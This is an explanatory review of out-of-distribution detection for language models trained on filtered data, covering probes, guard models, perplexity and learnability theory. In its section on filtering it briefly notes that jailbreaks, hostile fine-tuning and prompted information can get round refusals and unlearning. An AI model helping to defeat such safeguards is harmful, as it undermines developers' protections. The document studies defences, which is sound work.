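# Out-of-distribution detection without negative examples in language models trained on filtered data

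## What does it mean to detect a kind of text that training left out?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Developers of language models remove unwanted text, such as abuse, pornography and instructions for making weapons, from the training data, but later want the same model, or a tool built on it, to recognise such text when a user types it in. Whether a system trained only on acceptable text can do this depends largely on which part of the system was trained that way.

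OLMo 1B is an openly published language model with about a billion parameters. Its developers filtered toxic content out of the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested how well the model's internal activations separate toxic comments from harmless ones in CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. They trained a small classifier on the activations for 8,000 labelled comments, half of them toxic, and tested it on 2,000 others. The classifier therefore learned from thousands of toxic examples, even though the model's pretraining data contained very little abuse.

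"Toxic" has a fairly loose meaning here. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual definition, which is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Developers filter it with word lists, hand-written rules or classifiers. For the multilingual model in *Apertus* (2025), the developers trained a separate classifier on annotated text for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used the same basic method to filter out weapons-related text in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They scored every document, dropped those above a threshold, and pretrained from scratch on the rest.

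A filter of this kind is itself a classifier, and its builders trained it on labelled abuse that the language model never received. Filters also miss some undesirable text, so text described as absent from pretraining is nearly always just rare there. A rule that removes the worst 5%, for example, keeps whatever ranks just below. Even small remnants can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from stray phrases in them.

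### Positives, negatives and scores

In learning theory, a positive example is a member of the class to be learned, and a negative example is something outside it. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats correct statements as positive and statements that an expert has labelled incorrect as negative. By the same usage, acceptable comments are positive and abusive ones are negative. "Negative" has this sense in "detection without negative examples". Detection papers often use the terms the other way round, as doctors do, and call a case positive when it is what the test looks for.

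A detector is any procedure that gives an input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Suppose one scores ten comments, five abusive and five acceptable, with higher numbers for greater suspicion:

| Score | 95 | 85 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | abusive | abusive | acceptable | abusive | abusive | acceptable | abusive | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

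With the threshold at 55, the detector flags four abusive comments and one acceptable one. Its recall, the share of undesirable cases it flags, is 4/5, or 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases it flags by mistake, is 1/5, or 20%. Both rates rise as the threshold is lowered, so a single pair of rates is a poor basis for comparing detectors.

AUROC avoids this by covering all thresholds at once. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, and it equals the chance that a random undesirable case scores higher than a random acceptable one. The ten comments make 25 pairs of one abusive and one acceptable comment. The abusive comments at 95 and 85 score higher than all five acceptable ones, those at 65 and 60 score higher than four each, and the one at 35 scores higher than three. The abusive comment therefore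 scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5.

FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at a single threshold, set low enough to catch 95% of the undesirable cases. With five abusive comments, that means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to 35. The acceptable comments at 70 and 50 then get flagged too, and FPR@95 is 40%. FPR@95 can be poor even when AUROC is respectable. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports an average AUROC of 0.893 for a standard detector of unfamiliar images, but the same detector raised false alarms on 34.9% of ordinary images at 95% recall.

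Neither measure reflects how rare abuse is. If the detector uses the threshold of 55 on 10,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, and the two rates hold, it will flag 80 abusive comments and 1,980 acceptable ones. Fewer than 4% of the comments it flags will be abusive.

Now the trouble with "positive". Hendrycks and colleagues treat the out-of-distribution cases as the positive class, and for them FPR@95 means what it meant above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) has the opposite convention: ordinary images are positive, and the "false positive rate" is the share of outliers that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of the ordinary cases. On the ten comments, accepting all five acceptable ones means putting the threshold above 70, and the abusive comments at 65, 60 and 35 get through. That is 60%. The detector and its scores are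 the same, and the figure is 40% or 60% according to the convention. (AUROC comes out at 0.84 either way, provided the direction of the score flips along with the labels.)

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers cite one another's results but switch between the two versions without explanation. The confusion persists. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the 2017 convention, while much work on harmful text counts harmful cases as positive.

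### Where the undesirable examples are missing

Text is "out-of-distribution" only relative to a particular dataset. An abusive comment is out-of-distribution relative to OLMo's filtered corpus but in-distribution relative to the 8,000 comments used to train the classifier. Undesirable examples can be missing from the language model's training data, the classifier's training data, both or neither.

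| | Detector's training includes undesirable examples | Detector's training has only acceptable examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining includes undesirable text** | Absent from neither: a guard model trained on labelled safe and unsafe text | Absent from the detector's training only: a detector fitted to safe prompts, on top of an ordinary pretrained model |
| **Pretraining corpus is filtered or clean** | Absent from pretraining only: a labelled probe or fine-tuned classifier on a filtered model | Absent from both: a model trained on clean text alone, with its own surprise as the score |

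Guard models, the usual commercial solution, are safety classifiers that label a user's prompt or a model's reply as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, one of those described in *TRACE* (2026), is typical. Alibaba built it on its general-purpose Qwen3 models and trained it on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels. This is supervised classification, so it is relevant to detection without negative examples only as a baseline to beat.

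A one-class method is a detector fitted only to acceptable examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted theirs to about 40,000 safe prompts and flagged whatever lay too far from them. They describe the method as requiring no training on harmful examples, which is true of the detector itself. But the detector relies on three off-the-shelf encoders, networks that turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and these were probably trained on some harmful examples because their makers used broad collections of text. A good result here therefore shows that a detector can work without negative examples when it uses representations from a model that very likely had some.

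Most experiments on filtered models use labelled examples of the kind of text that was filtered out, so they don't test detection without negative examples. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models pretrained on data filtered for toxicity at different levels of strictness, and measures how well each identifies toxic text using labelled training sets. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, then trained a classifier on about two million labelled tokens to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. Wang and colleagues also used labelled data, in their case 8,000 comments.

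The usual instrument in such work is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on a model's internal activations. If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations that the model produces for a text *x*, the probe computes

score(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*,

a weighted sum plus a constant. The language model stays frozen. Only the weights *w* and the constant *b* change during the probe's training, and they change so as to put the labelled toxic texts on one side of zero and the harmless ones on the other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, fit one probe to each attention head of a model (a small component that moves information between tokens), using texts that people had marked as toxic or not. They take the probe's accuracy on held-back texts as a measure of how separable toxicity is in that head.

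A good probe on a filtered model shows that the difference between abusive and harmless text survives somewhere in *h*(*x*), and that a person with labelled examples of both can find it. This is not detection without negatives, because someone without the abusive examples would not know which *w* to choose out of all the directions in which texts differ. Labels can also be used to train a toxicity classifier without a pretrained language model. FastText, the type of classifier that Dolma's curators used to filter OLMo's corpus for toxicity, works from words and short word sequences. We can therefore learn little from a probe's score on one filtered model without comparing it to the same probe's score on a model with different pretraining. Wang and colleagues make such comparisons, as do Li and colleagues, but they measure the effect of pretraining on recognition *with* labels.

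That leaves the case where negatives are missing throughout. The simplest detector of this type is a language model trained on clean text, with perplexity as its score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model: for a text of *n* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

so a text whose every token had probability 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. The hope is that abuse will surprise a model that has read only, say, Wikipedia. *What's in the Box?* (2021) reports a test of this on a sample of web pages. High perplexity picked out many pages with sexual content but missed much of the hate speech that word counts and trained classifiers had flagged. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024), on small language models of the same sort, offers a reason: low-quality text that shares surface patterns with good text can still score well. Its remedy is a second model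 trained on spam, hate speech and other bad text, which is to say that it puts the negatives back. These are weak models by present standards, and their failure does not settle what a large one could do. But they are the honest test of the question, and experiments of this kind are much scarcer than probes.

### Teach or shelter

Whether developers should filter at all is an older dispute. In May 2021 Jeff Wu, whose job included work on fine-tuning, published *Filtering vs finetuning*, a short post about how to train an anti-racist language model. If a developer removes every racist document from the corpus, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis. The model's response then depends on how it generalises from the related essays and statements it did see, and nobody has decided what that response should be. Wu preferred to keep the documents, use pretraining to give the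 model knowledge, and then use fine-tuning (a second, shorter round of training on chosen examples) to instil behaviour, such as arguing against the thesis. In what he called a very imperfect analogy, parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter the child from it.

Wu expected better models to infer the intent behind a racist essay even if pretraining had included nothing like it. He therefore expected filtering to achieve less and less, and fine-tuning to need fewer examples. He conceded that fine-tuning is harder because it requires human effort and difficult decisions about what behaviour to aim for, and he had no strong opinion about what developers should deploy at the time.

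The forecast is good news for detection, because a model that can infer racist intent without having read racist essays should also be able to recognise a racist essay. Later critics of filtering argue almost the opposite, that a model needs exposure to such text to recognise it. They can cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which found that models trained on data more heavily filtered for toxicity were worse at identifying toxic text. Li and colleagues add that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. Both arguments count against filtering, but they cannot both be true of the same model.

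The case for filtering pretraining data starts from the weakness of safeguards added later. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse, but users get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written for that purpose) or further fine-tuning. "Unlearning" methods try to delete knowledge from a finished model, but a few steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo current ones. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering is especially useful for models with public weights, since anyone can retrain them and nobody can recall the copies. An attacker can't recover knowledge that the model never learned. Rathi and Radford also found that, contrary to Wu's expectation, filtering became more effective as models got larger, up to 1.8 billion parameters in their medical experiments.

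The evidence indicates that information left out of training is much harder, but not impossible, to elicit from a model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, and an attacker with enough suitable text can teach a model what its makers withheld.

Some of the disagreement arises because Wu wrote about racism, while O'Brien and colleagues studied biology. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small subset of documents, and fails for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. This is plausible, because a model can put together an insult from ordinary words but can hardly put together a laboratory protocol that way. If they are right, a developer who filters out abuse gets a model that is less inclined to produce it, though still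 able to, and that may be worse at recognising abuse written by others.

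## Why is one class of examples not enough in general?

The best possible detector compares two distributions, and acceptable examples come from only one of them. Suppose acceptable inputs have density *p*(*x*), undesirable inputs have density *q*(*x*), and a share π of all inputs is undesirable. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input *x* is undesirable is

P(undesirable | *x*) = π *q*(*x*) / ( π *q*(*x*) + (1 − π) *p*(*x*) ).

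If we divide the numerator and denominator by *p*(*x*), the formula depends on the input only through the likelihood ratio, *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Suppose 1% of inputs are undesirable. An input that is 200 times as probable under *q* as under *p* then has about a 67% chance of being undesirable, and one that is only 10 times as probable has about a 9% chance.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that among all detectors with a given false alarm rate, the one that flags the inputs with the highest *q*/*p* has the highest recall. Flagging a small region around *x* raises the false alarm rate in proportion to *p*(*x*) and recall in proportion to *q*(*x*). The best detector therefore starts with the regions that add the most recall per false alarm and stops when it reaches the allowed false alarm rate.

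With enough acceptable examples, a learner can estimate *p* very well, but these examples carry no information about *q*. (An unlabelled mixture of acceptable and unacceptable examples would carry some, but that is a different problem.) Anyone who builds a detector from acceptable examples alone therefore assumes something about *q*, explicitly or not.

### One detector, two kinds of undesirable input

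If inputs are single numbers and the acceptable ones follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the natural detector flags values far from the mean. Flagging values beyond ±1.96 gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

If the undesirable inputs follow N(4, 1), this works very well, because about 98% of them lie beyond the cut. A detector designed with knowledge of this *q* would flag only values above 1.645 and would catch about 99%. Not knowing *q* therefore lowers the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

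Now suppose the undesirable inputs follow N(0, 0.5²), with the same mean as the acceptable ones and half the spread. They lie almost entirely inside the acceptable range, and the same detector catches about 0.01% of them. The likelihood ratio here is 2·exp(−1.5*x*²), which is highest at zero, so the best test flags the values closest to the mean. With a 5% false alarm rate, it flags everything within 0.063 of zero and catches about 10% of the undesirable inputs.

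| Undesirable inputs | Caught by flagging beyond ±1.96 | Caught by the best test for that *q* |
|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 98% | 99% |
| N(0, 0.5²) | 0.01% | 10% |

The second row reflects two separate difficulties. The gap between 10% and 100% is due to overlap, because the two distributions produce many of the same values and no detector can tell those apart. The gap between 0.01% and 10% is due to not knowing *q*. Scoring by distance from the mean gets an AUROC of about 0.30 against the narrow distribution, well below guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.70, but the builder couldn't learn from the acceptable data that it should be reversed, and reversing it would ruin the detector for N(4, 1).

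Text has a counterpart to the narrow distribution, which may look contrived. Some undesirable material, such as spam made of stock phrases, uses more ordinary wording than the acceptable material.

### Low density as a guess about *q*

What does a detector assume about *q* when it flags whatever has low density under *p*? Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, gave an exact answer. They start from the observation that a density is always a density relative to something, a reference distribution μ. Let *h*(*x*) be the density of the acceptable data relative to μ, and let the detector flag *x* when *h*(*x*) ≤ ρ. Now imagine an ordinary classification problem in which a share *s* of the cases comes from the acceptable distribution and the rest comes from μ. By Bayes' rule,

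P(acceptable | *x*) = *s* *h*(*x*) / ( *s* *h*(*x*) + 1 − *s* ).

This exceeds one half exactly when *h*(*x*) > (1 − *s*)/*s*. Setting *s* = 1/(1 + ρ) makes the right-hand side equal to ρ. Thresholding the density at ρ is therefore the same as replacing *q* with the reference distribution μ and running the best classifier for telling acceptable data from μ when a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of cases comes from μ.

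Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform μ. In the Gaussian example, suppose inputs can lie anywhere from −10 to 10, so that a flat *q* has density 0.05. At ±1.96 the acceptable density is 0.058, or 1.17 times the flat one. The detector that flags inputs beyond ±1.96 is therefore ideal if about 54% of inputs are undesirable and those are spread evenly from −10 to 10. It does well against N(4, 1) because both that distribution and an evenly spread *q* put most of their mass far from zero, but it does badly against N(0, 0.5²), which puts most of its mass near zero.

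The equivalence also justifies the common practice of drawing artificial negatives from μ and training a classifier to tell them from the real data. Steinwart and colleagues built a detector this way and showed that it converges on the right region as the amount of data grows. They also valued the practice for testing, because they could draw unlimited negatives from a known μ. They strongly believed that no one could determine from acceptable test data alone, with guaranteed accuracy, how close a detector had come to the correct low-density region. The resulting error rate is measured against μ, so for a detector of abuse it is informative only to the extent that abuse resembles draws from μ.

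### Low density depends on the coordinates

A flat *q* might seem the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. The trouble is that a distribution that is flat in one description of the data is not flat in another. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build their argument on the change-of-variables formula. If *y* = *f*(*x*) re-describes each input without losing information, the density of the new description is

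*p*_Y(*y*) = *p*_X(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|,

with a determinant in place of the derivative when there are several dimensions. Density falls where *f* stretches the space and rises where *f* squeezes it.

Which inputs have the lowest density depends on how the inputs are represented. Suppose *x* is uniform on [0, 1], so its density is 1 everywhere, and a detector flags the least dense 5% of inputs. If the inputs are represented by their squares, the density at *x*² is 1/(2*x*), because the derivative of *x*² is 2*x*. This density is lowest near *x* = 1, so the detector flags inputs with *x* above 0.95. If the inputs are represented by their square roots, the density at √*x* is 2√*x*, which is lowest near *x* = 0, so the detector flags inputs with *x* below 0.05. Both detectors use the exact *p* and have the same false alarm rate, but they flag none of the same inputs.

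Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a distribution with positive density on a convex space and any continuous positive score bounded away from zero, there are coordinates in which each input's density equals its score. A change of coordinates can therefore reverse a ranking of inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

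They also constructed an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black and roughly one in a thousand white. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but their range of colours is a thousand times smaller than that of the black pixels, so both have the same density. A density detector flags only pixels of one particular dark grey.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides *p* and *q* by the same factor, which cancels. Zhang and Wischik therefore argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is the principled method, not merely a fix for density scores that give bad results. But using the ratio requires someone to supply a *q*.

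Language models assign probabilities to strings of discrete tokens, so the stretching argument doesn't carry over directly. Le Lan and Dinh point to a looser equivalent, in which choices such as the tokenisation or the language determine whether two inputs with nearly the same meaning count as one outcome or two. If a remark has a thousand equally likely wordings, each wording has a thousandth of the remark's probability, so an equally likely blunt remark with only one wording will look far more ordinary.

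The original problem applies fully to detectors that work on a network's internal representation, because the encoder determines the coordinates. The encoder can also help. If it places harmful prompts far from safe ones, a simple distance detector like the one Ganguly and colleagues built works, and the information about *q* came from the encoder's training.

### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no score, whether based on density, distance or anything else, works for every possible *q*, even if it uses perfect knowledge of *p*. Their proof, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, is short enough to outline here.

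We can group all inputs by the score the detector gives them. Unless nearly every input has a different score, some groups contain several inputs. We can then construct a distribution *q* of undesirable inputs from the distribution *p* of acceptable ones by shifting probability between inputs in the same group while keeping each group's total probability unchanged. *q* differs from *p*, but its scores have exactly the same distribution. At any threshold, the detector therefore flags the same share of undesirable inputs as of acceptable ones, so its recall equals its false alarm rate and its AUROC is 0.5.

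They illustrate this with a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, whose density depends only on distance from the origin. In one construction, they take draws from it and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All the points now lie in two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin are unchanged, so a density score separates them from ordinary draws no better than chance. A detector designed with knowledge of the new distribution, *q*, could catch 10% of its points at a 5% false alarm rate. In a second construction, they move every point around its circle, centered on the origin, onto the diagonal line. The density score again does no better than chance, but a detector that checked for points on the line would make no mistakes, since an ordinary draw has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

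The theorem shows that every score has some *q* that defeats it, but that *q* may depend on the score. The *q* in the proof also produces only inputs that *p*, the acceptable distribution, could have produced. A developer may reasonably answer that abuse isn't limited to such inputs.

### Is the model at fault, or the method?

Researchers began to dispute whether real outliers lie inside or outside the range of the acceptable data after some surprising results with images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper concluded that likelihoods alone could not identify the training set or inputs like it. Many researchers had expected otherwise. For example, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little assumed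 in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019) that a perfect density estimator could solve outlier detection.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the models. No one would expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, however many samples they took. If a house number can never appear, the two supports (the sets of inputs that each distribution can produce) are disjoint. The true *p* of a house number is then zero and stays zero under any change of coordinates, so a perfect model would detect every house number.

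A model can also be nearly optimal at predicting acceptable data and still fail to detect undesirable data. In their example, the acceptable distribution is uniform over a million items and the undesirable distribution covers 10,000 others. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability from the acceptable items to the undesirable ones, so that each acceptable item has probability 0.99 in a million and each undesirable item has 1 in a million. The model's average loss on acceptable data rises only from 13.82 to 13.83, and 99% of what it generates is acceptable, but it ranks every undesirable item as more probable than every acceptable one. Training to minimize average loss puts almost no pressure on a model to rank them correctly.

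They also trained an image model on pictures of clothing and tested whether its likelihoods separated these from handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.097. When they changed the training objective to push down the likelihood of digits, the same architecture reached 1.000, with only slightly worse likelihoods on clothing. The architecture was therefore capable of making the distinction, but it learned to do so only when training included negative examples.

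Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two distributions have disjoint supports. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to either set of images makes its density positive everywhere, and intuitions about where high-dimensional distributions put their mass have been wrong before. They think even a perfect model could fail.

When the supports do overlap, a better model of *p* may make a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues took a trained image model as the true distribution and fitted a smaller, deliberately undertrained model to 40,000 samples from it. In detecting photographs of celebrities as out-of-distribution, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the undertrained model 0.98. This is possible because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is *p*/*q*, and an error in estimating *p* can happen to move the score closer to that ratio.

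One popular response to the image failures was to flag inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable, because typical draws from a high-dimensional distribution have close to average log-probability. This rule catches a narrow Gaussian hidden inside a wide one in many dimensions, but not in one dimension, where a 5% false alarm rate again means flagging only inputs beyond ±1.96. It also fails on the flipped and diagonal distributions, because it still depends only on *p*(*x*).

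Zhang and colleagues add that the choice of accepted region is arbitrary. In a long sequence of draws that each have a 75% chance of being 1, the all-ones sequence is the most probable single outcome, but it is not typical. Replacing any typical sequence in the accepted set with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable.

Whether the distributions of acceptable and abusive text overlap depends partly on how texts are labeled. If the label depends only on the words, the distributions can't overlap, because each text has only one label. If it also depends on who is speaking and why, the same sentence can be acceptable in a history lesson and abusive in a message to a stranger, so a detector given only the sentence can't always be right.

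### Disjoint supports are not enough

If the supports are disjoint, perfect knowledge of *p* would give perfect detection, but a learner has only a finite sample. The question in learning theory is whether some procedure is guaranteed to get close to the best achievable error as the sample grows, for every pair of distributions (*p*, *q*) that might arise. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied this question for several sets of possible pairs.

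If every pair is allowed, the answer is no for any set of rules that offers a real choice about what to flag. The learner sees the same acceptable data whatever *q* is, so its rule has to be nearly the best available on both acceptable and undesirable inputs, which is impossible when the distributions overlap.

Fang and colleagues then consider the case where no input can come from both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and show that detection often still can't be learned. Their theorem applies when every input is flagged by at least one available rule, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the set of rules has finite VC dimension. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, with labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension guarantees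 that learning succeeds. They also prove matching impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose a threshold.

In a finite example, half of a trillion possible inputs are acceptable and half are undesirable, but the learner doesn't initially know which. The inputs within each half are equally likely. After seeing a million acceptable examples, the learner knows only the labels of those inputs. For any other input, it can do no better than guess whichever label is more common.

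The positive results require strong assumptions. When the number of possible inputs is finite and there is a single acceptable class, detection with disjoint supports is learnable if and only if the learner can choose from essentially every possible way of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged. The learner can then succeed by accepting the inputs it has already seen and flagging all others. But there are about 10^470 possible texts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so learnability in this sense has no practical use for text.

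Fang and colleagues also study the case where only finitely many acceptable distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. They prove that learning then succeeds if and only if, for each acceptable distribution, a single rule is close to optimal both on that distribution and on every undesirable distribution that might accompany it. This condition depends on what the undesirable inputs may be, so acceptable data can't confirm that it holds.

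Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether the standard was too strict. Fang and colleagues had required uniform learnability, in which a sample size fixed in advance has to suffice for every possible pair of distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner may keep drawing examples for as long as the particular distribution demands, provided it eventually stops. (This is closer in spirit to identification in the limit, the older study of learning a language from correct sentences alone.)

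Disjoint supports are not enough even then. If a share α of test inputs is undesirable, no procedure can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) across all such cases. When 10% of inputs are undesirable, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts everything. The proof of this bound also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' paper, that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever some available rule makes no errors. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except a single point, and the set of these rules has VC dimension 1.

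They went on to work out which further assumptions help:

| What the learner may assume | Sample size may depend on the distribution | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Learnable | Learnable if the acceptable region has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities has a known degree of smoothness | Learnable | Learnable if the acceptable region has a known maximum width |
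| Disjoint supports and a convex acceptable region, in two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The same, with acceptable data that have a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

If a gap separates the two classes, so that no undesirable input lies within a distance τ of any acceptable one, the learner can accept everything within τ of each example and never accept an undesirable input. As examples accumulate, the accepted region covers more of the acceptable inputs. Convexity guarantees that every point between acceptable points is also acceptable, but this may not help much, because the acceptable inputs that occur may lie almost entirely on the rim of a disc. The polygon drawn through any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so it misses nearly all of those inputs.

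Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. This is plausible for images of clearly different things. But changing one word can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one, so whether there is a gap between the two kinds of prompt, and how wide it is, depends on how the prompts are represented.

### What an assumption can buy

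Some assumptions are strong enough to make negative examples unnecessary. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) works through the textbook case, where a target rectangle in the plane, with sides parallel to the axes, contains every acceptable point and no undesirable ones. The learner draws the tightest such box around the acceptable examples, and the detector accepts only points inside it. Since the target contains all the examples, it also contains the box, so the detector never accepts an undesirable point. It can only err by rejecting acceptable points between the box and the edge of the target.

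To bound these, mark off a strip along each side of the target, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the acceptable inputs. If the sample has at least one point in every strip, the box reaches into all four, and the false alarm rate is at most ε. The chance that *m* examples all miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)^*m*, which is at most exp(−ε*m*/4), so the chance that they miss any of the four is at most 4·exp(−ε*m*/4). Keeping this below δ takes

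*m* ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

examples. For a false alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence, 351 are enough. More dimensions cost more examples, but the growth is mild. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives the optimal sample size as proportional to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε, where *d* is the VC dimension, which for boxes is twice the number of dimensions.

The guarantee depends entirely on undesirable points lying outside the target. In the Gaussian example, the corresponding detector accepts any value from the smallest to the largest acceptable value seen, so it would accept nearly everything from N(0, 0.5²).

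The same method works with any set of candidate rules: it accepts an input only if every candidate that accepts all the examples also accepts that input. Learning theorists call the accepted region the closure of the sample. As long as the true rule is among the candidates, the closure lies inside the truly acceptable region, so the method never accepts a negative. But the closure may be so small that the method flags nearly everything. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount the classical result that learning from acceptable examples alone is possible exactly when the regions formed by intersecting finitely many candidates have finite VC dimension. Boxes meet this condition because they have finite VC dimension and intersecting them gives more boxes.

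Halfspaces, the regions on one side of a straight line or flat surface, can't be learned from acceptable examples alone in two or more dimensions, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. If the inputs are a million points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so all the undesirable inputs might be at any one point. A single undesirable example would identify that point, but after a few thousand acceptable examples almost every point is still a candidate. If the learner accepts the points it hasn't seen, it may accept every undesirable input, and if it flags them, it will flag nearly all the acceptable inputs.

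A linear probe is a halfspace in the space of a model's activations. Halfspaces are among the easiest things to learn from labelled examples of both acceptable and undesirable inputs, but they can't be learned in general from acceptable examples alone. Knowing that undesirable inputs are fairly rare doesn't help. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that the classical limits persist even when acceptable inputs are guaranteed to make up a minimum share of the total.

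The problem is harder if the learner must return one of the candidate rules, such as a halfspace rather than a polygon. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues found the exact condition under which learners that may use randomness can do this. The candidate rules must have finite VC dimension, and for any sample there must be a bounded-length list of rules consistent with it, such that only a small fraction of the list accepts any given point outside the closure. The learner can then pick a rule from the list at random and keep its expected error on undesirable inputs low.

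*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives a set of rules with VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that a deterministic learner exists. The construction needs a very large uncountable set of possible inputs. Texts are finite strings, so there are only countably many of them, and for countable sets the same paper gives an ordinary combinatorial test for whether such a learner exists.

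A learner can do better if it may ask questions. In the model with which Leslie Valiant founded this branch of learning theory, the learner receives acceptable examples and may also ask whether an input it chooses is acceptable. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that such a learner can learn some sets of rules that cannot be learned from acceptable examples alone, but not all those that can be learned from labelled examples of both kinds.

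## Can a learner that sees only correct statements find out which are wrong?

In general, a learner that sees only correct statements cannot work out which statements are wrong, even with unlimited examples and time. The theory behind this answer began with E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of language learning, which was prompted by the claim that infants learn grammar from correct sentences alone. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that this claim is now contentious, and some researchers argue that parents do supply negative examples. Gold's model describes what a learner could achieve if it never ran out of examples.

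### Gold's game

In this theory a language is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about chemistry. The learner starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃, and so on. An adversary picks one of them as the target, K, and shows the learner its strings one at a time. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each string the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, it names K every time, whether or not it can tell that it has reached that point.

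If the adversary also shows the strings outside K and labels every string as in or out, the learner can succeed with any countable list of candidates, one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, the learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K differs from K on some string, and the label on that string eliminates it. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually settles on K.

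Without the labels, examples can rule out a candidate language that is missing a string in K, but not one that contains all of K and more, because every string the learner sees also belongs to the larger language. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) recounts Gold's result that if a list of candidates includes every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify every language on the list from correct examples alone. The regular languages, which are the sets of strings that the simplest pattern-matching programs can recognise, form one such list.

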